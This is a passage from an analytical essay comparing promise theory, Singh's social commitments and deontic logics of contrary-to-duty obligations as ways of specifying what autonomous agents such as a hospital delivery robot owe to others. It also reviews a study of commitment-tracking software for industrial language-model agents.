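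Burgess considers impositions generally ineffective, because the receiver may not notice them or may have no reason to comply. He compares promises to the internet protocol TCP, which sets up a connection with the receiver before sending data, and impositions to UDP, which just sends it. The comparison weakens the case for impositions less than he suggests, because UDP works well for voice calls and many other purposes. UDP does require a program already listening at the other end, which fits the remark in *Promise Theory* that impositions generally work only where suitable promises already exist.

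The corridor rule can take effect in this way if the robot has promised in advance to follow the managers' rules. The managers then have authority over the robot in the theory's sense, and the promise can cover rules they haven't written yet. Alternatively, the robot can promise directly to stay out of the corridor. The engineer has to include one of these promises explicitly, because not promising to enter the corridor isn't the same as promising to stay out.

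A robot that arrived this morning may have promised neither. The hospital could make its own promise conditional, giving robots access to the building only if they promise to follow its rules. This gives the managers most of what they wanted from the rule, provided they control the front door.

In *Promise Theory*, unlike in deontic logic, a permission is a promise of access from whoever controls the thing being used. Nobody has promised the robot access to the visitors' lift, so it has no permission to use the lift, but it hasn't promised to keep out either.

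### Who decides whether the robot kept its promise?

Any agent in the scope of a promise can assess whether the promiser kept it. Each agent uses its own information and clock, so the robot may record an arrival at 11:59 while the nurse records 12:01. The theory provides no official verdict. Bergstra and Burgess say that a promiser has kept a promise in absolute terms if every agent in its scope agrees that the promise was kept. To reduce disagreements, a hospital could have both agents promise to use the ward clock.

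Observers may also infer promises that nobody has made. In an example from *Promise Theory*, a thief sees a vending machine release chocolate for a coin and guesses that it responds to the coin's size, when it may respond to the weight. Similarly, hospital staff who have watched a robot avoid the isolation corridor for a month might infer that it will always do so, even though it may simply have had no deliveries on the other side.

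Burgess has recently moved towards such statistical judgements. In April 2026, Burgess defined intent as the selection of one course of action from several. A few weeks later, *Quantitative Promise Theory* defined it as a persistent bias in behaviour that shows up in a stable probability distribution over a long period. An observer can look for this bias without knowing how the agent works inside.

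The later paper gives a formula for keeping a running average with very little memory:

new average = λ × old average + (1 − λ) × latest value

Here λ is a number below 1 that determines how slowly the observer forgets. If the robot has been 5 minutes late on average and is 15 minutes late today, setting λ to 0.8 gives a new average of 7 minutes. A lower λ gives more weight to the latest delivery. One of the paper's examples includes advice to use a high λ for responding quickly to new data, but with this formula a high λ slows the response.

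The statistical definition suits routine behaviour better than the noon delivery, which happens only once and so has no distribution of its own. Taken literally, the definition also oddly implies that a robot which is regularly ten minutes late intends to be late, even if its engineers designed it to be punctual.

### What CFEngine shows

CFEngine, the software that promise theory was meant to explain, keeps computers in the configuration that their administrators want. Each computer runs its own agent, which compares the machine with a policy and corrects any differences. No central controller has to send it step-by-step commands.

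Suppose the policy is that only the administrator can read a certain file. If other people can read it, the agent changes the file's settings. If the settings are already correct, the agent does nothing. Burgess calls this convergence and expresses it in two equations, which in simplified notation are:

- repair(any state) = promised state
- repair(promised state) = promised state

An agent can therefore repeat a repair without doing harm, whatever state the machine started in. Burgess contrasts this with one-off commands from remote administrators who lack detailed knowledge of the machine.

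Burgess calls the worldwide use of CFEngine a watershed that proved autonomous agents could run on a massive scale. He wrote the software, so his judgment isn't independent. CFEngine also came eleven years before promise theory, so its early success didn't test the theory's predictions. That success does support the more modest claim that engineers can manage large numbers of computers by describing the state they want and leaving the repairs to a local agent.

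This experience may not carry over to agents with more discretion. An administrator can set a computer's policy and also decide that the computer will accept it, and the computer has no other goals that could lead it to refuse. Burgess writes in *Quantitative Promise Theory* that simple agents tend to accept inputs uniformly, whereas animals and humans make much less predictable choices. He places chatbots between simple machines and human operators because they have to interpret their instructions.

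Even a simple hospital robot has tasks that don't converge. A robot restocking a shelf can leave it alone once it holds the ten boxes it should, but giving a patient a second dose may be dangerous, and a missed noon deadline can't be undone. Burgess seems to go too far in describing convergent outcomes as the only plausible safeguard for safety-critical goals. A robot that has carried an infection out of the isolation corridor can drive back, but the infection may already have spread.

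### The Downstream Principle

A promise has no effect on a receiver that doesn't accept it, so under Burgess's Downstream Principle, agents on the receiving end of a promise "have the ultimate power of decision over the outcome." Burgess argues that if a provider fails, the receiver has only its own policy to blame, since it could have arranged for other suppliers. *Promise Theory* gives the example of a doctor who promises a patient that some pills will bring a cure. If the patient doesn't take them, responsibility for the cure ultimately lies with the patient.

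Suppose the robot waits behind the cleaning machine until 12:30 and the delay harms the patient. The patient is furthest downstream, so the principle appears to make the patient responsible. This is much less plausible than in the doctor's case, because the patient didn't refuse anything and may have been unconscious.

The argument for the principle is mistaken because the power to stop something is not the power to bring it about. The nurse can refuse a delivery but can't make one arrive. The pharmacy can also prevent the delivery by keeping the medicine. If a delivery needs both an offer and an acceptance, the need for acceptance doesn't justify giving the receiver the final say.

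Burgess's definition of causal responsibility leads to a better answer. It ties an agent's responsibility to its freedom to get the service elsewhere. The patient had no such freedom, and so bears no causal responsibility for the delay. The nurse had some freedom if the ward kept a reserve dose or could send a porter, and if the nurse knew that the robot was stuck. None of the ten promises requires the robot to report a delay, so the engineer should add one that does. The principle is sensible advice for the people who plan the ward, because they shouldn't let a patient's treatment depend on a single robot.

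*Promise Theory* says that the principle is not a moral assessment. It leaves culpability to human judgement, norms and law, but still holds each promiser responsible for keeping its promises. Burgess's 2026 paper makes the same distinction but also says that users are always responsible for their use of a service because nobody forced them to use it. That may be fair to someone who relies on a chatbot's answer when other sources are available, but it isn't fair to a hospital patient. An investigator who followed this rule could also overlook the supplier that sold the robot and the managers who provided no backup.

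### What follows from a set of promises?

In the preface to the first edition of *Promise Theory*, Bergstra and Burgess admit that they "found no satisfactory logic of promises," but they give rules for some combinations of promises. One corresponds to the distribution principle of standard deontic logic. If the robot promises the nurse that it will deliver the medicine, and that it will log the delivery if it delivers the medicine, then it has also promised to log the delivery.

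However, the book and *Quantitative Promise Theory* both state this rule as an equivalence. That can't be right, because a robot that promises only to log a delivery has not promised to make one. An engineer who used the rule to shorten a specification could delete the promise to deliver. The rule is safe only for adding the conclusion while keeping the original promises.

Another rule combines two promises between the same agents by taking the union of their bodies. This works if each body is a list of services, but fails if each is a set of acceptable times, as in the example of overlapping delivery windows. A promise to arrive after 11:45 and a promise to arrive before 12:00 would combine into a promise to arrive at any time. So the engineer has to decide in each case what the sets contain.

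Beyond such rules, the theory has no general account of which promises follow from others. In their earlier paper, Bergstra and Burgess see no need for a notion of valid reasoning here and expect agents to learn from experience whether promising works. The theory therefore avoids Ross's paradox about delivering the medicine or burning it, but it also gives the hospital no general way to prove that a robot keeping all its promises will stay out of the isolation corridor.

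The theory also has no built-in notion of wrongdoing. It distinguishes promises that are kept, broken, withdrawn or expired, but Bergstra and Burgess set aside whether breaking a promise is wrong and consider the effect on trust instead. Suppose the robot withdraws its promise at 11:41, while it is stuck behind the cleaning machine. Under the theory, this is not a fault. The robot doesn't need to tell the nurse that it is withdrawing, because Bergstra and Burgess treat a later, incompatible promise as a withdrawal of the earlier one. If the robot promises a technician that it will spend the next hour at its charging station, it has withdrawn its promise to make the noon delivery.

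*Promise Theory* suggests that a commitment might be a promise that the promiser also promises not to withdraw. But the robot could withdraw the second promise too, so the nurse needs an arrangement that the robot cannot cancel on its own.

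## Writing a requirement as a commitment between two parties

On Singh's account of social commitments, the robot, as the debtor, can cancel its commitment to the nurse at any time. But the hospital can then decide whether the robot had a good reason and penalise it if not, whereas in promise theory a withdrawal is not a fault.

The usual notation is C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent), where the antecedent is the condition and the consequent is what the debtor has to bring about. Let h stand for "the pharmacy has handed over the medicine by 11:30" and d for "the medicine has reached the ward by 12:00". The robot's commitment is then:

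C(Robot, Nurse, h, d)

If the robot had committed to the delivery whatever the pharmacy did, the antecedent would be "true", which always holds.

### From message to delivery

The robot creates the commitment by sending its message. Singh explains that messages have such effects by convention, and conventions differ. A stockbroker's price quote only reports the last trade, but a shop's quote is an offer to sell. A quote between businesses may be valid for 30 days, and an airline fare for a minute. Similarly, a robot's message "I am on my way" might only describe what it is doing. The engineer therefore has to specify which of the robot's messages create commitments and how long those commitments last.

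When the pharmacy hands over the medicine, the antecedent comes true and the commitment becomes detached, so the robot now owes the delivery unconditionally. If the pharmacy misses the 11:30 deadline, the commitment never becomes detached, so the robot does not violate it by arriving with nothing. The robot discharges the commitment when the medicine reaches the ward. If the commitment is detached and noon passes without a delivery, the robot has violated it.

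A commitment can be discharged before it is detached. For example, a merchant who ships goods before the customer pays has discharged the commitment before owing anything.

The noon deadline is part of d because the notation has no separate place for time. If d meant only "the medicine has reached the ward", the robot could never definitely fail. *Empty Commitments* (2026), which studies promises made by language-model agents, adds a time window and a release condition to the notation.

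For Singh, whether a commitment is violated depends on what happened, not on anyone's state of mind. If a trustworthy friend promises him a lift to the airport but an emergency keeps the friend away, the friend has still violated a commitment, though with an excuse. Likewise, a robot stuck behind a cleaning machine at noon has violated its commitment to the nurse, whoever is to blame. Any duty to compensate the ward is a separate requirement.

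### Who may end or transfer a commitment

Singh's 1999 paper lists operations on commitments and who may perform them. The context is the organisation in which the commitment exists, here the hospital.

| Operation | Effect | Who may perform it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel | Ends the commitment without fulfilling it | The debtor, subject to the context's policies | The robot withdraws at 11:41. |
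| Release | Frees the debtor | The creditor or the context | The nurse no longer needs the medicine. |
| Delegate | Replaces the debtor | The new debtor or the context | A second robot takes over the delivery. |
| Assign | Replaces the creditor | The creditor, if authorised, or the context | The nurse goes off shift and a colleague takes over the claim. |

The later essay instead gives the original debtor the power to delegate. The 1999 version fits Singh's principles better, because a robot that could delegate on its own could commit a second robot that had not agreed. Neither version requires the nurse's agreement, although the nurse bears the loss if the second robot is less reliable.

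Releasing an agent from a commitment is simpler when everyone knows who the creditor is, which may be unclear in a group chat. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) examines this problem for language-model agents.

Singh compares two merchants who cancel an order, one who gives a refund after a tsunami destroys the factory and one who cancels because the goods will now sell for more. A marketplace might excuse the first and withdraw the second's credentials. A hospital could make the same distinction between a robot that cancels because its route is blocked and one that cancels to charge its battery. Unlike promise theory, which leaves each agent to make its own assessment, Singh's model has a body that can settle the dispute.

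The timing of a cancellation also matters. In a business protocol, Singh counts an agent as compliant if it discharges every commitment that becomes detached. By this test, the robot fails if it cancels at 11:41, because it already has the medicine. It would pass if it cancelled at 11:20, before the handover, even if the nurse had already prepared the patient. To protect the nurse before the handover, the hospital needs a cancellation policy, such as allowing the robot to cancel only after another robot has taken over the delivery.

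### Does the nurse have to accept?

Cristiano Castelfranchi, who helped establish the study of social commitments, holds that a commitment does not exist until the creditor accepts it. Singh requires only that the debtor declare it. In Singh's view, the robot has a commitment as soon as it sends the message, even if the nurse never replies.

Singh's main argument is about offers. A customer can ignore a merchant's offer for several days and then buy on its terms without separately accepting it. If acceptance created the commitment, it would be unclear what the merchant owed in the meantime.

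Castelfranchi worries that a declaration could be a threat. Somebody might "commit" to harming another person, who would become the creditor of a commitment they never wanted. Singh replies that the creditor can release the debtor, and that a malicious debtor could do the harm with or without a commitment. He adds that requiring the creditor's acceptance would still allow some unwelcome commitments. The members of an organisation might accept their president's commitment to punish any treasurer who embezzles, and one of them might later become treasurer.

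Singh's version works better for the nurse, who loses nothing by receiving an offer. Where one party does need the other's agreement first, the engineer can put that agreement in the antecedent:

C(Pharmacy, Robot, C(Robot, Pharmacy, h, d), h)

Here the pharmacy commits to hand over the medicine if the robot commits to deliver it after the handover. The same pattern can break the deadlock in which the pharmacy and the nurse each wait for the other to act first. If the pharmacy asks only for the nurse's commitment to prepare the patient, the nurse can commit immediately. The pharmacy then has to release the medicine, after which the nurse has to prepare the patient.

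### Drawing conclusions from commitments

*Semantical Considerations on Dialectical and Practical Commitments* (Singh, 2008) proposes a logic of commitments made up of postulates that a modeller can adopt or leave out. Below, ∧ means "and", and C(r, u) is a commitment between a fixed debtor and creditor.

- Discharge: u → ¬C(r, u). Once the medicine has reached the ward, the robot no longer has a commitment to deliver it.
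- Partial detachment: C(r ∧ s, u) ∧ r → C(s, u). A pharmacy commits to deliver medicine if the customer shows a prescription and pays. After the customer shows the prescription, the pharmacy has a commitment to deliver if the customer pays.
- Conjunction: C(r, u) ∧ C(r, v) → C(r, u ∧ v). A merchant who commits to ship the goods and commits to send the warranty has a commitment to do both.
- Consistency: ¬C(r, false). The robot cannot commit to the medicine both reaching the ward by noon and not reaching it by noon.
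- Nonvacuity: if r logically implies u, then ¬C(r, u). Nobody can commit that if the light is on, the light will be on.

Under the discharge postulate, the robot's commitment ends once the medicine is delivered, even if a porter delivers it. The consistency postulate applies to one debtor and one creditor at a time, so commitments to different people can still conflict.

Singh also recommends a monotonicity postulate, under which a commitment that holds on some condition also holds on any stronger condition. If the robot is committed to delivering when the pharmacy hands over the medicine, it is also committed to delivering when the pharmacy hands over the medicine and it is raining. This postulate conflicts with nonvacuity. Given C(h, d), monotonicity implies C(h ∧ d, d), because h ∧ d is stronger than h. Nonvacuity rules out this commitment, because h ∧ d already includes d. The same argument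 applies to any commitment, so adopting both postulates as written rules out all commitments. One repair is to limit monotonicity to conditions that don't already guarantee the consequent.

Another of the recommended postulates reintroduces Ross's paradox. It implies that a debtor committed to two things together is also committed to each one that is not yet true. "The robot delivers the medicine" is logically equivalent to "the robot delivers the medicine, and it delivers the medicine or burns it", so a robot committed to delivering the medicine is also committed to delivering it or burning it. The consequences are mild, because burning the medicine discharges only the derived commitment. The robot is still committed to delivering it, and the nurse still has grounds for complaint.

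### Why the logic does not use acceptable worlds

Explaining standard deontic logic in terms of acceptable worlds gives it a Kripke semantics. This semantics makes every logical truth obligatory, and a Kripke semantics for commitments would likewise commit the robot to every logical truth. The discharge postulate rules this out, because a logical truth already holds and the robot has nothing to bring about.

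Singh adapts an idea from the logician Krister Segerberg. For each moment, debtor, creditor and antecedent, the model lists everything the debtor is committed to. Nothing is added to the list automatically, even if it follows logically from something already on it. Each postulate corresponds to a separate constraint on the lists, so an engineer can adopt conjunction, for example, without adopting monotonicity. The disadvantage is that the popular tools for automatically checking a system against a formula work best with Kripke semantics.

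The logic covers practical commitments, which are commitments to act, and dialectical commitments, which are claims that something is the case, such as a stock quote that only reports a price. Partial detachment and conjunction hold for claims but can fail for actions, because u ∧ v requires both parts to be true at the same moment. If a merchant ships the goods on Monday and sends the warranty on Wednesday, the merchant has done both things but never at the same time. The same is true of a customer who shows a prescription in the morning and pays in the afternoon.

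An engineer can use only stable propositions, which stay true once they become true, instead of adding "at some time in the future" to each action. Singh thinks the added phrase would complicate specifications that people normally write without mentioning time. "The merchant has shipped the goods" is stable, but "the merchant is shipping the goods" is not. The robot's d is also stable, because the medicine's arrival by noon remains a fact afterwards. Conditions that can stop being true, such as "the nurse is at the ward door", are risky in any case, because the agents would have to synchronise to rely on them.

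### Commitments and goals

An engineer cannot find an agent's commitments by looking at its goals. Singh's example is an airline that sold 120 tickets for 100 seats. The airline's goal is to make money, and it overbooks because it predicts that some passengers won't come. If 20 stay away, it breaks no commitment. If more than 100 turn up, it compensates those left behind and still profits on average. The airline may sincerely believe that no more than 100 will come, so it need not be deceiving anyone.

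A hospital robot's scheduler might likewise accept twelve noon deliveries when the robot can make only ten, because nurses usually cancel two. An engineer who looked only at the robot's planned route would see ten deliveries, but twelve nurses would each be owed one. The consistency postulate allows this because each delivery is possible on its own and is owed to a different nurse.

A commitment should also leave out the debtor's private method of fulfilling it. Singh imagines a merchant who sells cello strings and always sends the oldest string in stock. If this policy were part of the commitment, customers could not check whether the merchant followed it, and any new merchant would have to track the age of its stock before joining the market. For the same reasons, the commitment to the nurse should not specify which lift the robot will use.

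### Four differences from obligations

Singh distinguishes commitments from obligations in four ways. A commitment arises from the debtor's own communications, the parties can release or transfer it, it has no moral overtone, and it exists within an organisational context.

The organisational context and the power to release or transfer a commitment are objections to the plain formulas of standard deontic logic more than to obligations in general, because a logician could extend a directed obligation to include a context and rules about who may waive it. The moral overtone depends on the kind of obligation. The duty to drive on the left in Britain, for example, has little moral overtone apart from the danger of ignoring it.

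The difference in origin is the most useful in practice. An engineer who finds C(Robot, Nurse, h, d) in a specification can look for the message that created it, which should show why the commitment exists and who may release the robot. The formula O¬c for the corridor rule has no such message to look for. But a robot that has communicated nothing has no commitment to stay out of the corridor. Singh's 1999 paper partly solves this problem by letting agents acquire commitments when they take on a role, such as hospital courier. It also defines obligations as kinds of commitment.

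### When the agents have different owners

Singh rejects regimentation for agents with different owners because the engineer who specifies how the agents interact doesn't control how they are built or used. A hospital can publish which commitments a courier's messages will create, but it cannot rewrite each supplier's planning software to make violations impossible. Requiring the creditor's consent to every cancellation would also be regimentation, which is one reason Singh lets debtors cancel and relies on penalties instead.

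The hospital may not be able to control the robots, but it still controls the building. It can lock the isolation corridor against any robot, whoever built it, just as an online marketplace can hold a buyer's payment until the goods arrive. Penalties also come too late for a patient who has caught an infection. It therefore seems reasonable for the hospital to rely on commitments and penalties to deal with late deliveries, which it can tolerate occasionally, and on a lock where a single violation could do lasting harm.

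### Collaboration contracts

Chesani, Mello and colleagues (2012) wrote in *Representing and monitoring social commitments using the event calculus* that, after more than a decade of research, the take-up of social commitments was "yet to come". They attributed this partly to shortcomings in the modelling languages. More recently, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Collaboration Contracts for Cross-Organizational Industrial Agents*, tried to put the model to industrial use with software that tracks agreements between agents that buy, supply and transport goods for different companies.

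Each commitment in this system specifies a debtor, a creditor, an antecedent, a consequent, a deadline, the evidence needed to show fulfilment, and a remedy. A commitment exists once the agreement takes effect, even if its antecedent is not yet true. For example, a buyer who has agreed to pay after accepting the goods already has a commitment, though no payment is due yet.

Such commitments are easy to forget when the companies change their agreement. Suppose a closed road delays a delivery and an agent proposes a new date without mentioning the payment. The software checks the proposal against its own ledger of outstanding commitments and rejects any amendment that does not deal with all of them. The companies can carry a commitment forward unchanged, waive it, excuse it under the agreed terms, or record it as discharged or breached, but a debtor cannot cancel a commitment on its own. New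 commitments take effect only after every company whose approval is required has confirmed the exact text. This requirement is closer to Castelfranchi's position than to Singh's.

Wang and colleagues tested parts of the system in simulated procurement and manufacturing, with agents built on fairly small Qwen language models. In 60 pairs of runs designed to expose forgotten obligations, agents with explicit records of commitments reached the correct outcome 23 times, and agents without them never did. Another test used 50 cases in which an amendment might omit an existing commitment. Agents finished with the correct set of commitments in 74% of cases when the software took its list from the ledger, and in 32% when it did not. In 50 ordinary cases, 30 outcomes were correct with or without the ledger check, so it seems to help specifically with the mistake it was designed to catch.

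A related safeguard had the opposite result. It made the software include commitments whose antecedents, such as the buyer's payment, had not yet come true. Agents succeeded in 1 of 50 difficult cases with the safeguard, compared with 10 of 50 without it. The records are not detailed enough to tell whether the safeguard blocked legitimate progress or whether agents without it took unsafe shortcuts. A separate set of 40 runs failed for a different reason. The first request to confirm a new freight charge named the buyer, but most draft agreements named the transport company as creditor. The system rejected the mismatch, and the simulation did not issue a corrected confirmation.

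Wang and colleagues also compared their software with a second version assembled from separate modules. The two versions produced correct results in 53 and 54 of 477 cases. In more than 90% of cases the agents never attempted the action the case was meant to test, so the results reflect the agents' difficulty in coordinating more than the merits of either version.

In one complete run, agents for three companies agreed on an order for 75 units, changed the agreement after a road closure, and finished the order. The first 20 units arrived late and the buyer waived the lateness, which is a release in Singh's terms. The new agreement counted those 20 units towards the total, and the other 55 arrived on time. The run passed all 68 checks of its deliveries, payments and approvals. The developers worked on a known case and stopped after a success, so the run shows that the software can support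 the whole process but not how often it would do so.

The late delivery in that run was unavoidable because the original agreement took effect at time 64 with a deadline of 65, and transport took two units of time. The software had checked only that the deadline was in the future. Singh's consistency postulate would not have ruled out this agreement either, because a physically impossible delivery is not a logical contradiction.

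## Specifying what the agent should do after a breach

In the simulated order, the buyer waived the late delivery. A nurse with a sick patient may not want to do that, and a robot still carrying the medicine at 12:01 has to do something. A rule that requires only delivery by noon doesn't specify what. The hospital can lock a corridor to prevent entry, but it has no similar way to guarantee that a delivery is on time, so the engineer has to write down what should happen after a missed deadline. Logicians call this a contrary-to-duty obligation, one that applies only once another obligation has been violated.

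### The noon delivery as Chisholm's paradox

Suppose that nurses assume a delivery is on time unless they hear otherwise. A false report of lateness would send a porter on a wasted trip. The hospital therefore has three requirements, and on this occasion a fourth sentence is also true:

- The robot ought to deliver the medicine by noon.
- It ought to be that if the robot delivers by noon, it sends no lateness notice.
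- If the robot does not deliver by noon, it ought to send a lateness notice.
- The robot does not deliver by noon.

This list leads to a contradiction in standard deontic logic (SDL), though nothing seems wrong with it. The list has the same form as Chisholm's 1963 example of a man who ought to go and help his neighbours. Let d stand for "the robot delivers by noon" and n for "the robot sends a lateness notice".

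| Line | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Od | Requirement |
| 2 | O(d → ¬n) | Requirement |
| 3 | ¬d → On | Requirement |
| 4 | ¬d | Fact |
| 5 | Od → O¬n | From 2, by distribution |
| 6 | O¬n | From 1 and 5 |
| 7 | On | From 3 and 4 |
| 8 | ¬O¬n | From 7, by the no-conflicts principle |

Lines 6 and 8 contradict each other. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a program that checked the robot's plans against these formulas could also prove that the robot may enter the isolation corridor.

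The two "if" requirements have different forms in the table, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that giving them the same form doesn't work either, because one of the hospital's requirements then adds nothing to the other lines. If line 3 becomes O(¬d → n), it follows from line 1 alone, because an "if" sentence of this kind is true whenever its condition is false. By the same reasoning, it ought to be that if the robot is late, it drives into the lift shaft. If line 2 becomes d → O¬n instead, it follows just from the fact that the robot is late.

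Giving up the no-conflicts principle removes the contradiction but leaves the robot obliged both to send the notice and not to send it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox*, a single such dilemma makes everything both obligatory and forbidden in SDL and closely related logics.

### A white fence is still a fence

Prakken and Sergot discuss a simpler case in *Dyadic Deontic Logic and Contrary-to-Duty Obligations*. The regulations for a holiday cottage forbid a fence, but if there is one, it must be white. Suppose there is a fence. Let f stand for "there is a fence" and w for "there is a white fence".

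1. O¬f, f → Ow and f are given.
2. Ow follows from the last two.
3. A white fence is a fence, so w logically implies f.
4. In SDL, whatever follows from something obligatory is also obligatory, so Of.
5. Of contradicts O¬f, by the no-conflicts principle.

Shea-Blymyer also derives a contradiction from this case, but uses necessitation to go straight from "there is a fence" to "there ought to be a fence". That step is invalid because necessitation applies only to sentences that can be proved by logic alone, and "there is a fence" can't be. If the step were valid, everything that happened would be obligatory and nobody could ever break a rule.

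The corridor rule has the same structure if the hospital also requires a robot that enters the isolation corridor to move through it slowly, because moving slowly through the corridor is a way of being in it. Dropping the principle used in step 4 would block the contradiction, but Prakken and Sergot want to keep at least a restricted form of it, since someone told not to kill should be able to infer that they ought not to kill by strangling.

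### Ranking the imperfect outcomes

Prakken and Sergot trace the trouble to the way SDL divides worlds into ideal and non-ideal ones, with no degrees in between. Bengt Hansson proposed in 1969 to rank them instead, and David Lewis and Lennart Åqvist were among those who developed logics of this kind. For the noon delivery, a sensible ranking from best to worst is:

1. The robot is on time and sends no notice.
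2. The robot is on time but sends a needless notice.
3. The robot is late and sends a notice.
4. The robot is late and sends nothing.

A conditional obligation, O(q | p), is true if q holds in all the best worlds where p holds. The best worlds where the robot is late (¬d) are those where it sends a notice (n), so O(n | ¬d) is true. The best worlds overall are those where it arrives on time and sends no notice, so Od and O¬n are also true. These don't contradict O(n | ¬d), which concerns only the best worlds where the robot is late. Shea-Blymyer repairs the fence case in a similar way with Horty's dominance ought, assigning a value of 9 to having no fence, 8 to a white fence and 7 to any other fence.

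However, the robot can't act on the result. Logicians call the step from "p" and "if p, it ought to be that q" to "it ought to be that q" factual detachment, and Hansson's logic does not allow it. The robot may know that it is late and that it ought to send a notice if it is late, but it can't conclude that it ought to send one. Its only unconditional conclusion about notices is that it ought not to send one, which is the wrong advice at 12:01.

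Unrestricted detachment would be wrong too. James Forrester's 1984 example is the rule that if someone kills, they ought to kill gently. If a man is going to commit a murder he could still avoid, that shouldn't give him a duty to commit a gentle one. A common compromise allows detachment only when the condition is settled, meaning that nothing can now change it. The robot has no duty to send a lateness notice at 11:40, because it could still be on time, but it does at noon, when its lateness is settled.

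This makes the meaning of "settled" important. José Carmo and Andrew Jones developed a logic in which an agent's decisions help determine what is settled, and therefore what its actual obligations are. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that people could then escape their obligations just by deciding not to fulfil them. For example, a robot that had planned to spend the next hour charging would owe the nurse a notice instead of a delivery. It is safer to define "settled" by the time left and the robot's top speed than by its plans.

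Ranking worlds also implies, oddly, that if the robot is late, it ought to be late, because the best worlds in which it is late are all worlds in which it is late. Once the lateness is settled, the restricted form of detachment turns this into an unconditional obligation to be late. That doesn't affect what the robot does next, but its current obligations at 12:01 will show no sign that it has done anything wrong. The software should therefore record a violation when it happens.

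Logics of conditional obligation can also drop rules unrelated to the breach. Prakken and Sergot imagine a code that forbids offering people cigarettes but requires anyone who kills someone to offer the victim a cigarette first. In logics like Hansson's, the two rules are consistent. Similarly, a specification could forbid the isolation corridor and also require any robot that is running late to take it, and it would still count as consistent. Prakken and Sergot want unrelated obligations to keep applying after a breach, but conclude that the standard methods for building such logics can't achieve this.

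### Obligations with times attached

Another repair is to specify when each obligation holds. At 11:00, the robot ought not to send a lateness notice at 12:05, because it ought to arrive on time. At 12:00, with the medicine undelivered, it ought to send one at 12:05. The two obligations are incompatible, but they never hold at the same time.

Detachment works well in this approach because the robot can draw its conclusion once the condition lies in the past. But the engineer has to state that the rule about notices is still in force at noon, because in the system the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, this doesn't follow from its being in force at 11:00.

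Attaching times to the rules doesn't resolve the white fence case, because the rule against fences and the rule about their colour apply at the same time. The encyclopedia gives a similar case of a cottage that ought to have no dog. It ought to have a warning sign if there is a dog, and no sign if there isn't. If there is a dog, the contradiction returns even when every sentence has a time attached. A robot moving slowly through the isolation corridor also breaks one rule while obeying the other.

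The bigger problem for the nurse is not hearing until 12:05 about a delay that began at 11:40. The engineer can add a separate rule that the robot warns the nurse whenever its estimated arrival time is after noon. This rule applies before any breach, so it isn't a contrary-to-duty obligation. The warning has to be a different message from the lateness notice because the cleaning machine might move and the robot might still arrive at 11:55.

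### Deliver, or failing that, notify

The approach closest to how people write contracts is a reparation chain. Governatori, Colombo Tosatto and Rotolo (2022), in *Avoiding Pragmatic Oddity*, use such chains in defeasible deontic logic, whose rules normally apply only if no stronger rule overrides them. The noon delivery becomes:

accepted order ⇒ d ⊗ n

The symbol ⊗ means roughly "failing that". When the robot has accepted an order, it is obliged to deliver by noon. If the software can also establish that the robot hasn't delivered by noon, the robot is obliged to send a notice. The original obligation remains in force, so the breach stays visible. A hospital can add further obligations to the chain, such as paging the ward manager if the notice doesn't go out.

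The chain is more precise than a separate rule that the robot ought to send a notice if it hasn't delivered by noon. Under that rule, the robot would have to notify the nurse even if the pharmacy had cancelled the order at 11:00. In a chain, a later link applies only if the earlier obligation was in force and the robot violated it.

Chisholm's contradiction doesn't arise if the engineer writes the remaining requirement as "if the robot has delivered by noon, it ought not to send a notice", because a late robot never meets the condition. The robot can then no longer work out in advance that, ideally, it will send no notice, but this is a small loss.

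A more practical risk arises because the logic accepts compensation for a breach, so the robot fails to comply with the norm as a whole only if it breaks the last link. If the hospital judged robots by that standard alone, one that was late every day but always sent a notice would look as good as one that was always punctual, so the hospital needs to count missed deliveries separately.

### The pragmatic oddity

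Even without the contradiction, a late robot can have two obligations, to deliver by noon and to send a lateness notice. SDL combines them into a single obligation, O(d ∧ n). To meet it, the robot would have to deliver on time and also announce that it was late. Prakken and Sergot named this the pragmatic oddity.

The odd combined obligation also arises under several other repairs. One is to read "if" as a counterfactual ("if the robot were late, it would be obliged to send a notice"). This allows factual detachment and avoids Chisholm's contradiction, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy proves that the combined obligation still follows.

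Governatori and colleagues combine two obligations only if neither depends on the violation of the other. Refusing to combine any obligations would be too strict, because a robot that ought to deliver the medicine and ought to get a signature would have no obligation to do both. An earlier version of their method relied on the order of steps in a proof, so it could give two answers for the same rules. Suppose a separate rule requires the robot to message the nurse about every order, late or not. A proof that used this rule first would allow the combination, and a proof that started from the missed deadline would block it.

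The newer method doesn't depend on the order. The software deletes the missed deadline, along with every rule that could establish it, and checks whether the obligation to send the message survives. If only the chain requires the message, the obligation disappears, so the software does not combine it with the obligation to deliver. If the separate rule also requires the message, the obligation survives, and "deliver and message the nurse" is a reasonable joint duty. Governatori and colleagues show that the computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the rulebook, so the method should be usable for large rulebooks.

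### Breaches and exceptions

Some proposals avoid contradiction by cancelling the original obligation. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* encodes Chisholm's example in a program that drops Jones's obligation to go and help as soon as it is clear that he isn't going. The paper defends this as what a human would do.

In Prakken and Sergot's example, a cottage must not have a fence, but if it has one, the fence must be white. Suppose the regulations add that a cottage by the sea may have a fence. The owner of a seaside cottage with a fence has done nothing wrong, because the exception removes the obligation. An inland owner with a white fence has obeyed the rule about colour but still owes any fine for having a fence. If a program drops the obligation in both cases, it can't be used to work out who should pay.

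The ASP paper treats breaches and exceptions alike. It uses the same pattern for Jones, who breaches an obligation, as for a diner who shouldn't eat with their fingers but must do so when served asparagus, which is an exception. In the hospital example, the robot's lateness is a breach unless the nurse had told it not to hurry, which would make it an exception.

### The missed delivery as a violated commitment

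Once noon passes, the robot has violated its commitment to the nurse and, as with a cancellation, the hospital can decide whether the blocked route excuses it. That decision doesn't tell the robot what to do with the medicine. A sanction, such as withdrawing the robot's access to the building, is something the hospital does. It changes the robot's behaviour only if the supplier or the robot's planning software takes the penalty into account. Singh treats compensation as a separate requirement, so the engineer needs a second commitment for the follow-up. Let v stand for "noon has passed without a delivery" and, as before, h for the pharmacy's handover:

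C(Robot, Nurse, h ∧ v, n)

The new letter is necessary because ¬d is already true at 11:40, when the medicine hasn't arrived but isn't late.

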